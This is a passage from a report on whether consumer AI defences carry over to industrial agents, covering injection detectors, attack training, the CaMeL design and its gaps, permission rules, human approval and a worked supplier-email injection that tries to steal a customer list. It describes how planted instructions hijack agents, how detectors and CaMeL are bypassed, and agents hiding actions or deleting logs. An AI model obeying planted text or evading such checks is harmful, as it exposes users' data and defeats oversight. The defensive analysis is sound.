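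- Refusing costs little. A chatbot user can rephrase a question or give up. A technician with a leaking pump needs an answer, and an agent that stops halfway through a job may leave it in a worse state than before.
- The provider sees the traffic. The developer of a public chatbot can look for suspicious patterns across millions of conversations. A company may run a downloaded model on its own machines, or have a contract that stops the developer from keeping its data.

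A company's public chatbot meets most of these conditions, so consumer defences need little change there. Internal assistants, agents and models connected to machinery are harder to protect because they process text from outsiders and their output leads to action.

### Refusal training

Indirect injection breaks two of the conditions that refusal training needs. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents against injections, points out that in a jailbreak the user's request is harmful, so the model only has to refuse it. In an indirect injection the user's request is harmless, and the attacker's text sits beside data that the model needs. If the pump maker's assistant refuses to use a poisoned email, the attack fails, but the technician doesn't find out when the seal is due. The assistant has to ignore the planted sentence and use the rest of the email.

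Refusals also become less reliable when a model has tools, even if the harmful request comes from the user. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) gave five open models matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, first in plain chat and then with tools such as one that places trades. An action counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by leaving out a required approval. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe action once it had tools.

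Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it was not especially cautious. It used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those uses was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

The deployer's system prompt made a large difference for some models. Safety reminders cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. A prompt that encouraged efficient tool use, which companies have an obvious reason to write, nearly doubled the rate for Mistral 7B, from 25% to 49%.

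The versions with tools mentioned those tools by name, so the wording may explain part of the gap. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept the prompts identical and still reported that violation rates rose from 0% in text-only use to as high as 85% with tools.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, call it a "category error" to protect agents by teaching them to refuse. They argue that refusal suits cases where the harm lies in the words, but that the safety of an action depends on what authority the agent has been given. They conclude that training cannot make actions safe. That seems too strong, since He and colleagues made agents much harder to hijack with a different kind of training. But Li and Zhao are right about refusals, which offer little protection when nothing in the request looks wrong.

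### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals

A company still needs its model to refuse some requests, such as an employee asking for help with fraud, and the company's own fine-tuning can weaken or undo those refusals. Qi and colleagues showed this earlier on an older Llama model. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of those versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

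The effect of fine-tuning on refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. Three datasets of general instructions with helpful answers weakened refusals in 54 of 63 versions made by a light form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. Maths problems and medical exam questions usually had little effect, though the maths problems raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning did more damage, raising compliance in two models from 1% and 3% to between 41% and 84%.

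Results also varied by chance. Versions that differed only in the random seed used in training were typically 5 points apart, and in one case 26. A company that checks its model's refusals once cannot assume that the model will still refuse the same requests after the next round of training on the same data.

On this evidence, fine-tuning on work orders in a fixed format would be less risky for the pump maker than fine-tuning on technicians' questions with helpful answers. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models became substantially less safe after training on the same set of maths problems. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had kept its refusals in Cao and colleagues' test. The training settings probably matter too, so choosing a narrow task does not guarantee that a model will stay safe.

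Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause. They trained linear probes on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart the two groups' scores were:

d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / spread of the scores

At the last token of the request, every version kept at least 97% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests in its internal activity. At the last token before the reply begins, versions with weakened refusals typically kept only 38%, compared with 87% for the others. Qi and colleagues found that safety training also has most of its effect where the reply starts.

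If so, repairing the model doesn't require teaching it again what is harmful. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying a pattern linked to refusal from the original model into the fine-tuned model's weights. This requires access to the weights, so a company that fine-tunes through a developer's service has to rely on the developer to do it.

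### Content classifiers and injection detectors

Consumer safety classifiers detect dangerous subjects, which planted instructions rarely mention. Companies therefore use injection detectors, which are classifiers trained to recognise text meant to redirect a model. The performance of these detectors varies widely with the kind of text they check.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes several detectors trained on a mixture of jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts, then tested on collections not used in training. No detector was best on every test. One based on the small language model DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks similar to its training data when the threshold allowed 1% false positives, but it caught 34% of harmful requests from another collection. In a test where the harmless prompts deliberately contained suspicious words such as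 "ignore", a simple detector based on word frequencies had the best overall score.

They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made tool for companies. It matched or beat their own detectors on a standard set of injections. When it had to distinguish attacks from the harmless lookalikes, it caught none of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate.

Those tests used prompts, but an agent mostly reads what its tools return, such as records, emails and confirmations. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two collections of simulated office and customer-service tasks. Liu ran each task's correct sequence of tool calls twice, once clean and once with planted instructions, and labelled every output that changed as an injection. A third collection, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and code.

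The table shows the percentage of injections that each of six detectors caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The last column shows the percentage of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which the detector raised at least one false alarm at its default setting.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 59.8 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 17.5 |
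| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 28.9 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 69.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 2.1 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

A buyer who looked only at BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which misses nearly every injection in AgentDojo. Akinrele and Gowda ran ProtectAI v2 inside LLM Guard, so the same detector did well on standard injections but caught almost nothing in office records.

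Liu traces the differences to the format of the training data. PIGuard's training data included more than 1,100 BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool outputs containing instructions it had seen in training and 56% of those containing instructions it had not. For the two detectors whose training data could be inspected, performance depended on whether that data was formatted like the text they later had to check.

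False alarms are more disruptive in an agent than in a chat window. One of the outputs that PIGuard flagged was only a confirmation that a password had been updated. The chance of a false alarm also grows over a long job, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated tries. At a false-positive rate of 1%, independent errors would interrupt 18% of harmless jobs with 20 tool outputs. How often a detector raises false alarms is easier to predict than how well it detects attacks. Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to do so on τ-bench (a rank correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.28 for detection), and a company can count false alarms on its own ordinary data without staging any attacks.

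How much a detector disrupts legitimate work also depends on what the software does after an alarm. Liu counted a task as stopped once a detector flagged anything in it. In tests by He and colleagues, the agent carried on. With PIGuard, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on harmless AgentDojo tasks fell from 40% to 35%, but another small model's did not fall. Success rates could drop much further during attacks, because the detectors discard the whole output, including the data the user needs. With the PromptGuard detector, one type of injection succeeded in only 0.2% of runs, but the agent completed the user's task in only 16%, half the rate without a defence. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the work could set off the detector on purpose.

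Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request and asked whether each output tried to make the assistant do something else. Even with the request, the models caught only 54% to 78% of injections in the two agent collections, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. Most approaches also missed injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task. All these figures are upper limits, because none of the attacks adapted to the detector.

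Classifiers can carry over if a company chooses one trained on material like the company's own, measures false alarms on its own records, and assumes the classifier will miss some attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, also advises against relying on detection alone.

### Lightweight filters on small open models

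Some companies run small open models on their own hardware to save money or keep data in-house, and must supply their own filters. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested five lightweight defences on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 74 elaborate jailbreak prompts.

The weakest defence was an input filter that looks for known phrases and patterns. About 42% of the jailbreak prompts still worked on Llama 3.2 3B with it in place. Adding safety rules to the system prompt left about 39% working on the same model. Comparing each prompt with a database of known attacks, or generating several answers and taking a vote, gave results in between.

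The best defence had a second model check each answer before the user saw it. This check left a jailbreak success rate of about 9.5% for Llama 3.2 1B and zero for two other models. The check can double response time, which matters more for an alarm than for a maintenance report.

The researchers used harder prompts for these tests than for the undefended models, so the results can't be used to calculate how much each filter helped. Some zeros also need careful interpretation because several models often returned nothing at all, which counted as safe. A maintenance assistant that returns nothing hasn't leaked anything, but it hasn't done its job either. A checker that looks for harmful content also wouldn't flag a work order that names the wrong pump.

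### Training on attacks

Developers can train a model against injections much as they train it against jailbreaks, by collecting attacks that work and teaching the model to resist them. He et al. tested whether more attacks make for better training.

Researchers used two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer 33%. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each generator's collection of attacks and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of 40 test tasks, and the other copy in 27.5%. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and with a second training method in which the model imitates correct actions instead of learning from trial and reward.

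| Source of the attacks | Number collected (Qwen / Llama) | Qwen, trial and reward | Qwen, imitation | Llama, trial and reward | Llama, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 / 1,671 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 / 1,783 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE | 8,299 / 2,112 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

The larger of the first two collections gave the worse result in three of the four settings, but the evidence is weak. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the main result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If both copies were equally vulnerable and the tasks independent, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten. The other three differences are one or two tasks each. The researchers also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected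 Qwen model, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

The proposed explanation is more persuasive than the comparison alone. An attack generator that finds one trick, such as announcing that the user's task is already finished, earns its reward by repeating it. Both generators have checks for variety, but RL-Hammer could pass its checks by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The model trained on these attacks then learns from thousands of versions of a few tricks.

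PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives its generator an extra reward for new ones:

extra reward = success × (1 − share explained by known techniques)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so an unusual attack that fails scores zero. A reworded version of an old attack also scores close to zero, because known techniques explain it almost completely. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of the three and gave the lowest hijacking rates in every setting. Size itself therefore does no harm, and variety is the more likely reason for the improvement, although the three collections also differed in other ways.

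The full system also trains the model to check, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the planned action serves the user's request. Each token gets a higher reward if the model is more likely to produce it when told to ignore the injection than when told to obey it. These per-token rewards identify which part of the response went wrong, whereas a single score for the whole task can teach the model to give up whenever something looks suspicious.

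The older methods could make agents give up on harmless tasks. Imitation training on the first two collections cut Llama's success rate on these tasks from 40% to about 16%, while after PIPETTE training it was 41%. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still hijacked PIPETTE-trained agents in up to 10% of the hard tasks. Before that training, the most vulnerable of these models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was hijacked in 92.5% of them.

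The attackers in these tests were small models using standard instructions, and stronger ones might do better, as they did against the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The tests are still good evidence that training on attacks can carry over if the attacks are injections, the techniques vary, and the model must complete its task to earn its reward. A company that rents a model can't do this training itself, but it can ask the supplier how many distinct techniques the training covered, which is more useful to know than the number of attacks.

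### Does jailbreak resistance predict injection resistance?

Few studies measure resistance to both jailbreaks and injection on the same models, so a company choosing a model may find plenty of jailbreak scores but little evidence of whether they also indicate resistance to injection. Jaiswal and colleagues measured both on a small scale, with 94 injection prompts and 73 jailbreak prompts, and got usable results on both for five models.

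| Model | Successful injections, of 94 | Successful jailbreaks, of 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 36 |

The two rankings are almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.1). This result is not conclusive, because the test covered only five small models and between 18 and 31 of the jailbreak attempts on each model timed out. The injections were also typed in directly, and some used role-play, so they resembled jailbreaks more than a poisoned email would.

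Results for larger models are mixed on whether resistance to jailbreaks goes with resistance to planted instructions. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of more than 120 models, ranked GPT-5 second for jailbreak resistance among models offered through an online interface. But in *INFUSE* (2026), a test of planted instructions, GPT-5 was compromised in 26% of attacked runs, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 often treated instructions in files as necessary steps of the job, and it finished the user's task in 94% of attacked runs, so a user might not notice the attack. Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the lowest attack success rates in Cisco's jailbreak tests and the lowest in the injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. A developer that works hard on both problems could produce that result even if neither kind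 of resistance causes the other.

Fine-tuning a model for a single task may make it more resistant to prompt injection but weaken its refusals. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that models fine-tuned this way were roughly four to ten times less vulnerable to injection than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which failed every time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the models themselves were different. Still, a model that has learned to do only one job is plausibly less likely to follow new instructions.

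Resistance to one form of injection may not extend to another either. *TRACER* (2026) calls it a central but under-tested assumption that training against injections in one channel, such as retrieved documents, also protects a model in others, such as messages from another agent. It is even less certain that resistance to jailbreaks extends to injections, and companies should treat this as unproven.

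### Red-teaming and bounties

Red-teaming carries over well to industrial deployments. It needs a system that testers can attack and somebody who can fix what they find, and neither depends on who the real attacker is or whether the harm shows in the text. The results of the developer's own red-teaming don't carry over, because its testers attacked the developer's product, with that product's system prompt and filters.

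*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the model and the jailbreak the same, changed only system prompts unrelated to safety, and found that the model's resistance changed too. The pump maker's instructions about seals and service intervals might therefore make its assistant easier or harder to attack than the model was when its developer tested it. The pump maker would have to test the finished assistant to find out.

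The testers should also use the kinds of attack the system is likely to face. For the maintenance assistant, that means sending supplier emails and checking the resulting work orders, as well as typing hostile questions. Findings by He and colleagues suggest that testers should group successful attacks by technique, since 1,000 successes may come from three weaknesses.

Bounties need more adaptation. Thousands of strangers can try a public chatbot, but a company can't invite them into an assistant that holds its customers' records. It could offer testers a copy with invented data, at some expense, or rely on its software supplier's bounties. A supplier's bounty will find flaws in the shared product but miss those in the company's own prompt and connections.

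### Account bans and rate limits

Account controls are the clearest example of a consumer defence that does not carry over. If an email hijacks the maintenance assistant, the misuse is logged under the account of the technician who asked about a seal. Suspending that account punishes the victim and leaves the email in place for the next person who asks. Blocking the sender helps a little, but an attacker can easily get a new address, and the email may have come from a real supplier's hacked account.

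Rate limits offer little protection because a planted instruction may need to work only once. They also interfere with legitimate work, since an agent that handles every incoming order can send more requests in an hour than a person sends in a week.

Account-level controls keep some value in two cases. The company can identify an employee who tries to jailbreak the assistant, whereas most chatbot developers can't identify their users. And the developer's limits still apply to an outsider who rehearses a prompt injection on a personal subscription.

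### Reviewing stored conversations

Reviewing past conversations requires someone to have records of them. The model's developer may have only some of these records, or none if the model runs on the deploying company's own servers. Jaiswal and colleagues mention the lack of central monitoring as a particular weakness of downloaded models.

The deployer is often better placed to watch for unusual behaviour, and the Frontier Model Forum brief assigns it that job, along with keeping audit logs where appropriate. The brief recommends doing both in the software that connects the model to its tools, because every action passes through there. A useful log would include the email the assistant read, the action it took and the person it was working for, because the conversation alone may show only an ordinary question and a plausible answer.

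The log may also have to go back a long way, because some agents keep notes between tasks. A planted instruction can stay in those notes and take effect weeks later, after the original email is gone. The log is also sensitive, since it collects confidential text from across the company in one place.

A single bad action by an agent may cause damage before anyone reviews its log, but reviewers can still find other infected records, correct pending work orders, and learn what to test next.

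### Fast repair

When a developer retrains a classifier for a model that it hosts, every customer gets the fix at once. A company that downloaded the model has to notice the problem, get a new version and install it. If it fine-tuned the old version, it must repeat the fine-tuning and check the refusals again, because they can vary a lot between runs.

A plant that has to test each new version needs a way to delay changes to the model while applying urgent fixes to the software around it. In the EchoLeak case, for instance, blocking the route through images was one way to stop the leak, and it required no retraining.

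Responsibility for repairs is also less clear than for a chatbot. The fault may lie in the model, in a supplier's software or in the company's own settings. ServiceNow's customers had to make most of the changes themselves. A company needs to know in advance who will repair what, and how it will operate until the repairs are done.

### The verdicts

These verdicts apply to internal assistants, agents and models connected to machinery. On a company's public chatbot, where the attacker is usually the user, all eight defences carry over with little change.

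| Defence | What it relies on | What is different in industry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | harm shows in the request; refusing costs little | planted text can look ordinary, and the job still has to be done | does not carry over against injection; still useful against harmful requests from staff |
| Content classifiers | harm shows in the text; few false alarms | detectors often fail on unfamiliar kinds of records | carries over with changes: match the training data to the company's records and test on them |
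| Training on attacks | the training attacks resemble real ones | the model must ignore planted text and finish the task | carries over with changes: use varied injections and reward finished work |
| Red-teaming | testers can attack the real system | the developer's results may not apply to the company's version | carries over, if testers attack the finished deployment |
| Bug bounties | outsiders can reach the system | the system holds confidential data | carries over with changes: use a copy with invented data |
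| Account bans and rate limits | the attacker is the account holder | the account belongs to the victim | does not carry over, except against insiders |
| Stored-conversation review | the provider sees the traffic | the developer may see little, and one action can do the damage | carries over with changes: the deployer logs sources and actions |
| Fast repair | the provider can update the system for everyone | downloaded, fine-tuned and plant-tested versions lag behind | carries over with changes: agree who repairs what, and test before use |

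## What has to be built around the model?

A company can limit the damage a deceived model does by controlling what the model reads, which data it can reach and which actions the surrounding software will carry out. These controls work even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. In tests, the strictest designs stopped nearly every prompt injection, but agents using them completed fewer ordinary tasks. Such designs can't verify a supplier's figures, and ordinary software faults can let attackers bypass them.

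### Three abilities that are dangerous together

An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it can read private data, takes in text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. An attacker can then plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch confidential data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the theft. After cases like EchoLeak, suppliers usually block the agent's way of sending data out. But a customer who connects tools from several suppliers may recreate the trifecta, and no single supplier can prevent that.

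Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages a user's inbox and receives a spam message containing instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from real private data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. If a job requires the assistant to read untrusted mail, access private data and write to untrusted recipients, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

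Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing records. The pump maker's assistant can't send anything out, so it lacks the full trifecta. But it reads suppliers' emails, uses internal records and drafts work orders, so under a strict reading of Meta's rule it needs supervision.

An agent that satisfies the rule can still give a false answer. Meta counts misinformation among the less serious results of an injection and doesn't claim to prevent it. In a factory, misinformation could be the most serious result, because a technician may act on the answer.

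### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Many useful jobs need all three abilities. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a design that lets an agent keep all three but controls how they combine. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

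1. A planning model reads the request, but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes every tool call.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes. It has no tools and can only return values, such as an email address, in a format that the program sets.
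4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy written in code. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The first three steps follow a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. They prevent a line in the notes from adding a new action, because the planning model has already written the program. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that an attacker who can edit the notes could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address for Bob. The agent would then follow a correct plan and send the document to the attacker.

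The labels deal with this. If the program computes a value *v* from two others, *x* and *y*, then

sources(v) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(v) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann and Bob may read a report, and Bob and Carol may read a memo, a summary that combines the two may go only to Bob, because only he may read both. An address taken from the notes stays labeled with that source, so a policy can require the user's approval before the agent sends anything to it.

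### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

AgentDojo's simulated office work includes 97 harmless tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL let through two attacks when its designers tested it on AgentDojo. In one of these, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the scoring software wrongly counted this as obeying it. In a later comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

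Findings differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. But in the *SecureClaw* test, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to fit their test, which may have lowered its score.

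When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, turning on the policy checks roughly halved its completion rate, to 37.5%. No attacks succeeded with the checks on, though some did when they were off.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial tasks such as finding which sensors on a chiller could reveal an overheating compressor. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These runs used no security policies, so a real deployment would probably see a larger drop.

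Most of the failures happened because the planning model has to write the program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can change its plan when it finds something unexpected, but CaMeL can only follow branches that the planner wrote in advance. In several runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the program continued anyway. A maintenance assistant could produce a wrong work order this way even without an attacker.

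CaMeL's other real failure in its designers' tests came from a task in which the agent had to pay a bill by following instructions in a file. An attacker who replaces the file changes the payment without adding any unexpected step. Garby and colleagues found that four designs struggled with such cases or with the same scoring error. A policy can block every payment based on an untrusted file, but then the agent can't do the job.

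The planner can also undo the separation by itself. When asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, it once wrote a loop that would carry out whatever the file contained.

CaMeL's data tracking also has gaps. It labels a variable when the program changes it, but an unchanged variable can also reveal a secret. If a program clears a flag only when a balance is low, a flag that is still set shows that the balance is high. CaMeL's software also retries a program after a policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocks it can depend on a secret, so a retry can reveal something about that secret. Each yes-or-no answer reveals little, but *n* answers can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, so 20 would be enough to identify one balance among a million.

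### Later designs

Giving each agent its own CaMeL isn't enough to protect a company that uses several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent included the summary in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request and added the email to the outsider. ServiceNow's agents had a related weakness when they handed tasks to one another.

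The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. For each model, the table shows the percentage of 949 attacked runs in which the attack succeeded, on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
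| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Flash Lite's low rate without protection probably reflects limited ability more than resistance to attacks. It completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted.

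CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, as it happens. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. Their software turns the program into a map of every state it could reach, then tests rules such as

Always (ticket open ⇒ Eventually (ticket closed))

If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the program. This avoids discovering halfway through a long job that a required approval is missing. The map simplifies loops, so the software sometimes rejects a safe program.

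Garby and colleagues tried to recover the tasks that agents can't complete under strict policies. Their agent, Randori, runs on a small programming language, with a computer-checked proof that its labels catch every forbidden flow. Randori's planner can "endorse" an untrusted value, which leaves a visible record in the program. Randori completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. Attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, and in both the agent had endorsed a false payment file.

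Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because websites change and the planner can't see them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that separating planning from reading raised token use to about 1.9 times that of an unprotected agent. Adding a check in which two models inspected the page in different ways raised token use to 6.6 times the unprotected level. The check was still unreliable at distinguishing fake cookie notices from real ones, and it missed an attack that altered the pixels of an image.

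### The official advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells companies to expect some prompt injections to succeed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, NCSC technical director David C warned web developers against relying on the comparison with SQL injection that gave prompt injection its name. Unlike a database, a language model has no separation between commands and data for developers to enforce.

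David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he doubts that they can ever fully fix a language model. Developers should therefore use safeguards outside the model to restrict what the system can do. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

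He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't open the pump maker's customer database, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

On 30 April 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on agents (NSA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. Many companies already use agents more widely than that, and the guidance acknowledges that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure.

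One of its hypothetical cases resembles the pump maker's. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent had permission to do all of this. The agencies advise companies to check permissions at each action and to use separate agents for reading and acting.

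### Least privilege and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. An agent asked to summarise recent transactions, for example, does not need to be able to send money. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in banking tests by Garby and colleagues, the attacker needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use, so least privilege would deny that access.

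The other 47 combinations show its limits, since an agent that pays bills must be able to make payments. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests restrictions on the permissions agents pass to one another, found the same difficulty. In 14 of the failures it analyses (78%), the attack needed the same type of action as the user's task. The restrictions also reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

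A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can reach only chosen files and networks. It limits the damage if a hijacked agent runs harmful code, but it doesn't prevent misuse of whatever the company has placed inside it. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that users have to turn on sandboxing themselves in some widely used agents. One of these is OpenClaw, whose documentation warns that its sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

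### Human approval and its limits

Approval works best for a few consequential actions, such as a payment to a new account. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that people who receive constant requests may start approving everything. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Meta warns that users may confirm a warning without reading it. These warnings are reasonable, but none of these sources measures how often approvers miss an attack.

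The approver also needs accurate information, because a hijacked agent may hide a harmful action in its reply, as often happened in the injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. An approval screen should therefore show the recipient, amount and attachment from the tool call instead of the agent's description.

The joint guidance recommends that several agents approve moderate-risk actions and that a person also approve high-risk ones. People would see fewer requests, but agents that read the same planted text may all make the same mistake. Where possible, making actions reversible is a better way to reduce approvals, because people can check a sample afterwards.

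Logs help with actions that nobody approved in advance. David C recommends recording failed tool calls as well as successful ones, since attackers usually need several attempts and the failures may reveal them. The agencies add that an agent shouldn't be able to alter its own logs. In another of their hypothetical cases, an agent that installs security updates deletes the firewall's logs because an employee asked it to tidy up.

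### The pump maker's email

Suppose the pump maker has extended its maintenance assistant to look up customers and send email. An attacker takes over a supplier's account and sends a notice about a seal. The notice raises the seal's service interval from 4,000 to 8,000 hours and contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to email the customer list to an outside address. The next day, a technician asks the assistant when a pump's seal is due for service.

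First, suppose the company relies on a filter that catches 95% of planted instructions, and the model follows 2% of those it reads. Each email then has a 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% chance of stealing the list. If the attacker tries 200 different emails, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 18%. Once the model follows a planted instruction, nothing else prevents the theft, because the assistant has permission to open the list and send it. The false interval is even more likely to get through, because it contains no instruction for the filter to find, and Watson and colleagues found that models often accept such figures.

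Now suppose the company separates the permissions. The planning model receives only the technician's question. It writes a program that looks up the seal in the approved manual, searches the suppliers' emails, compares the intervals and drafts a work order. A quarantined model reads the notice, but can return only a number of hours. The program has no step that opens the customer list or sends email, and the software blocks both tools for this job. An attacker therefore can't use the hidden line to steal anything, even if the quarantined model follows it completely.

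The 8,000-hour figure still reaches the program, labelled as coming from a supplier's email. A policy requires a maintenance engineer to approve any interval that differs from the manual's. Until the engineer decides, the assistant gives the technician the manual's figure of 4,000 hours. The engineer sees both figures and the original email, then phones the supplier on the number in the company's own records. If the assistant drafts 200 work orders a month and four contain a changed figure, the engineer has only those four to check and has time to call about each.

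This protection has drawbacks. Somebody has to write the policies and keep the manual up to date. A genuine safety notice has to wait for the engineer, so urgent ones need a faster route. A technician can no longer tell the assistant to read the supplier's email and do whatever it asks, because the planner couldn't determine which steps to write. The check also fails if somebody copies the false figure into the manual.

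### Lockdown Mode and its bypass

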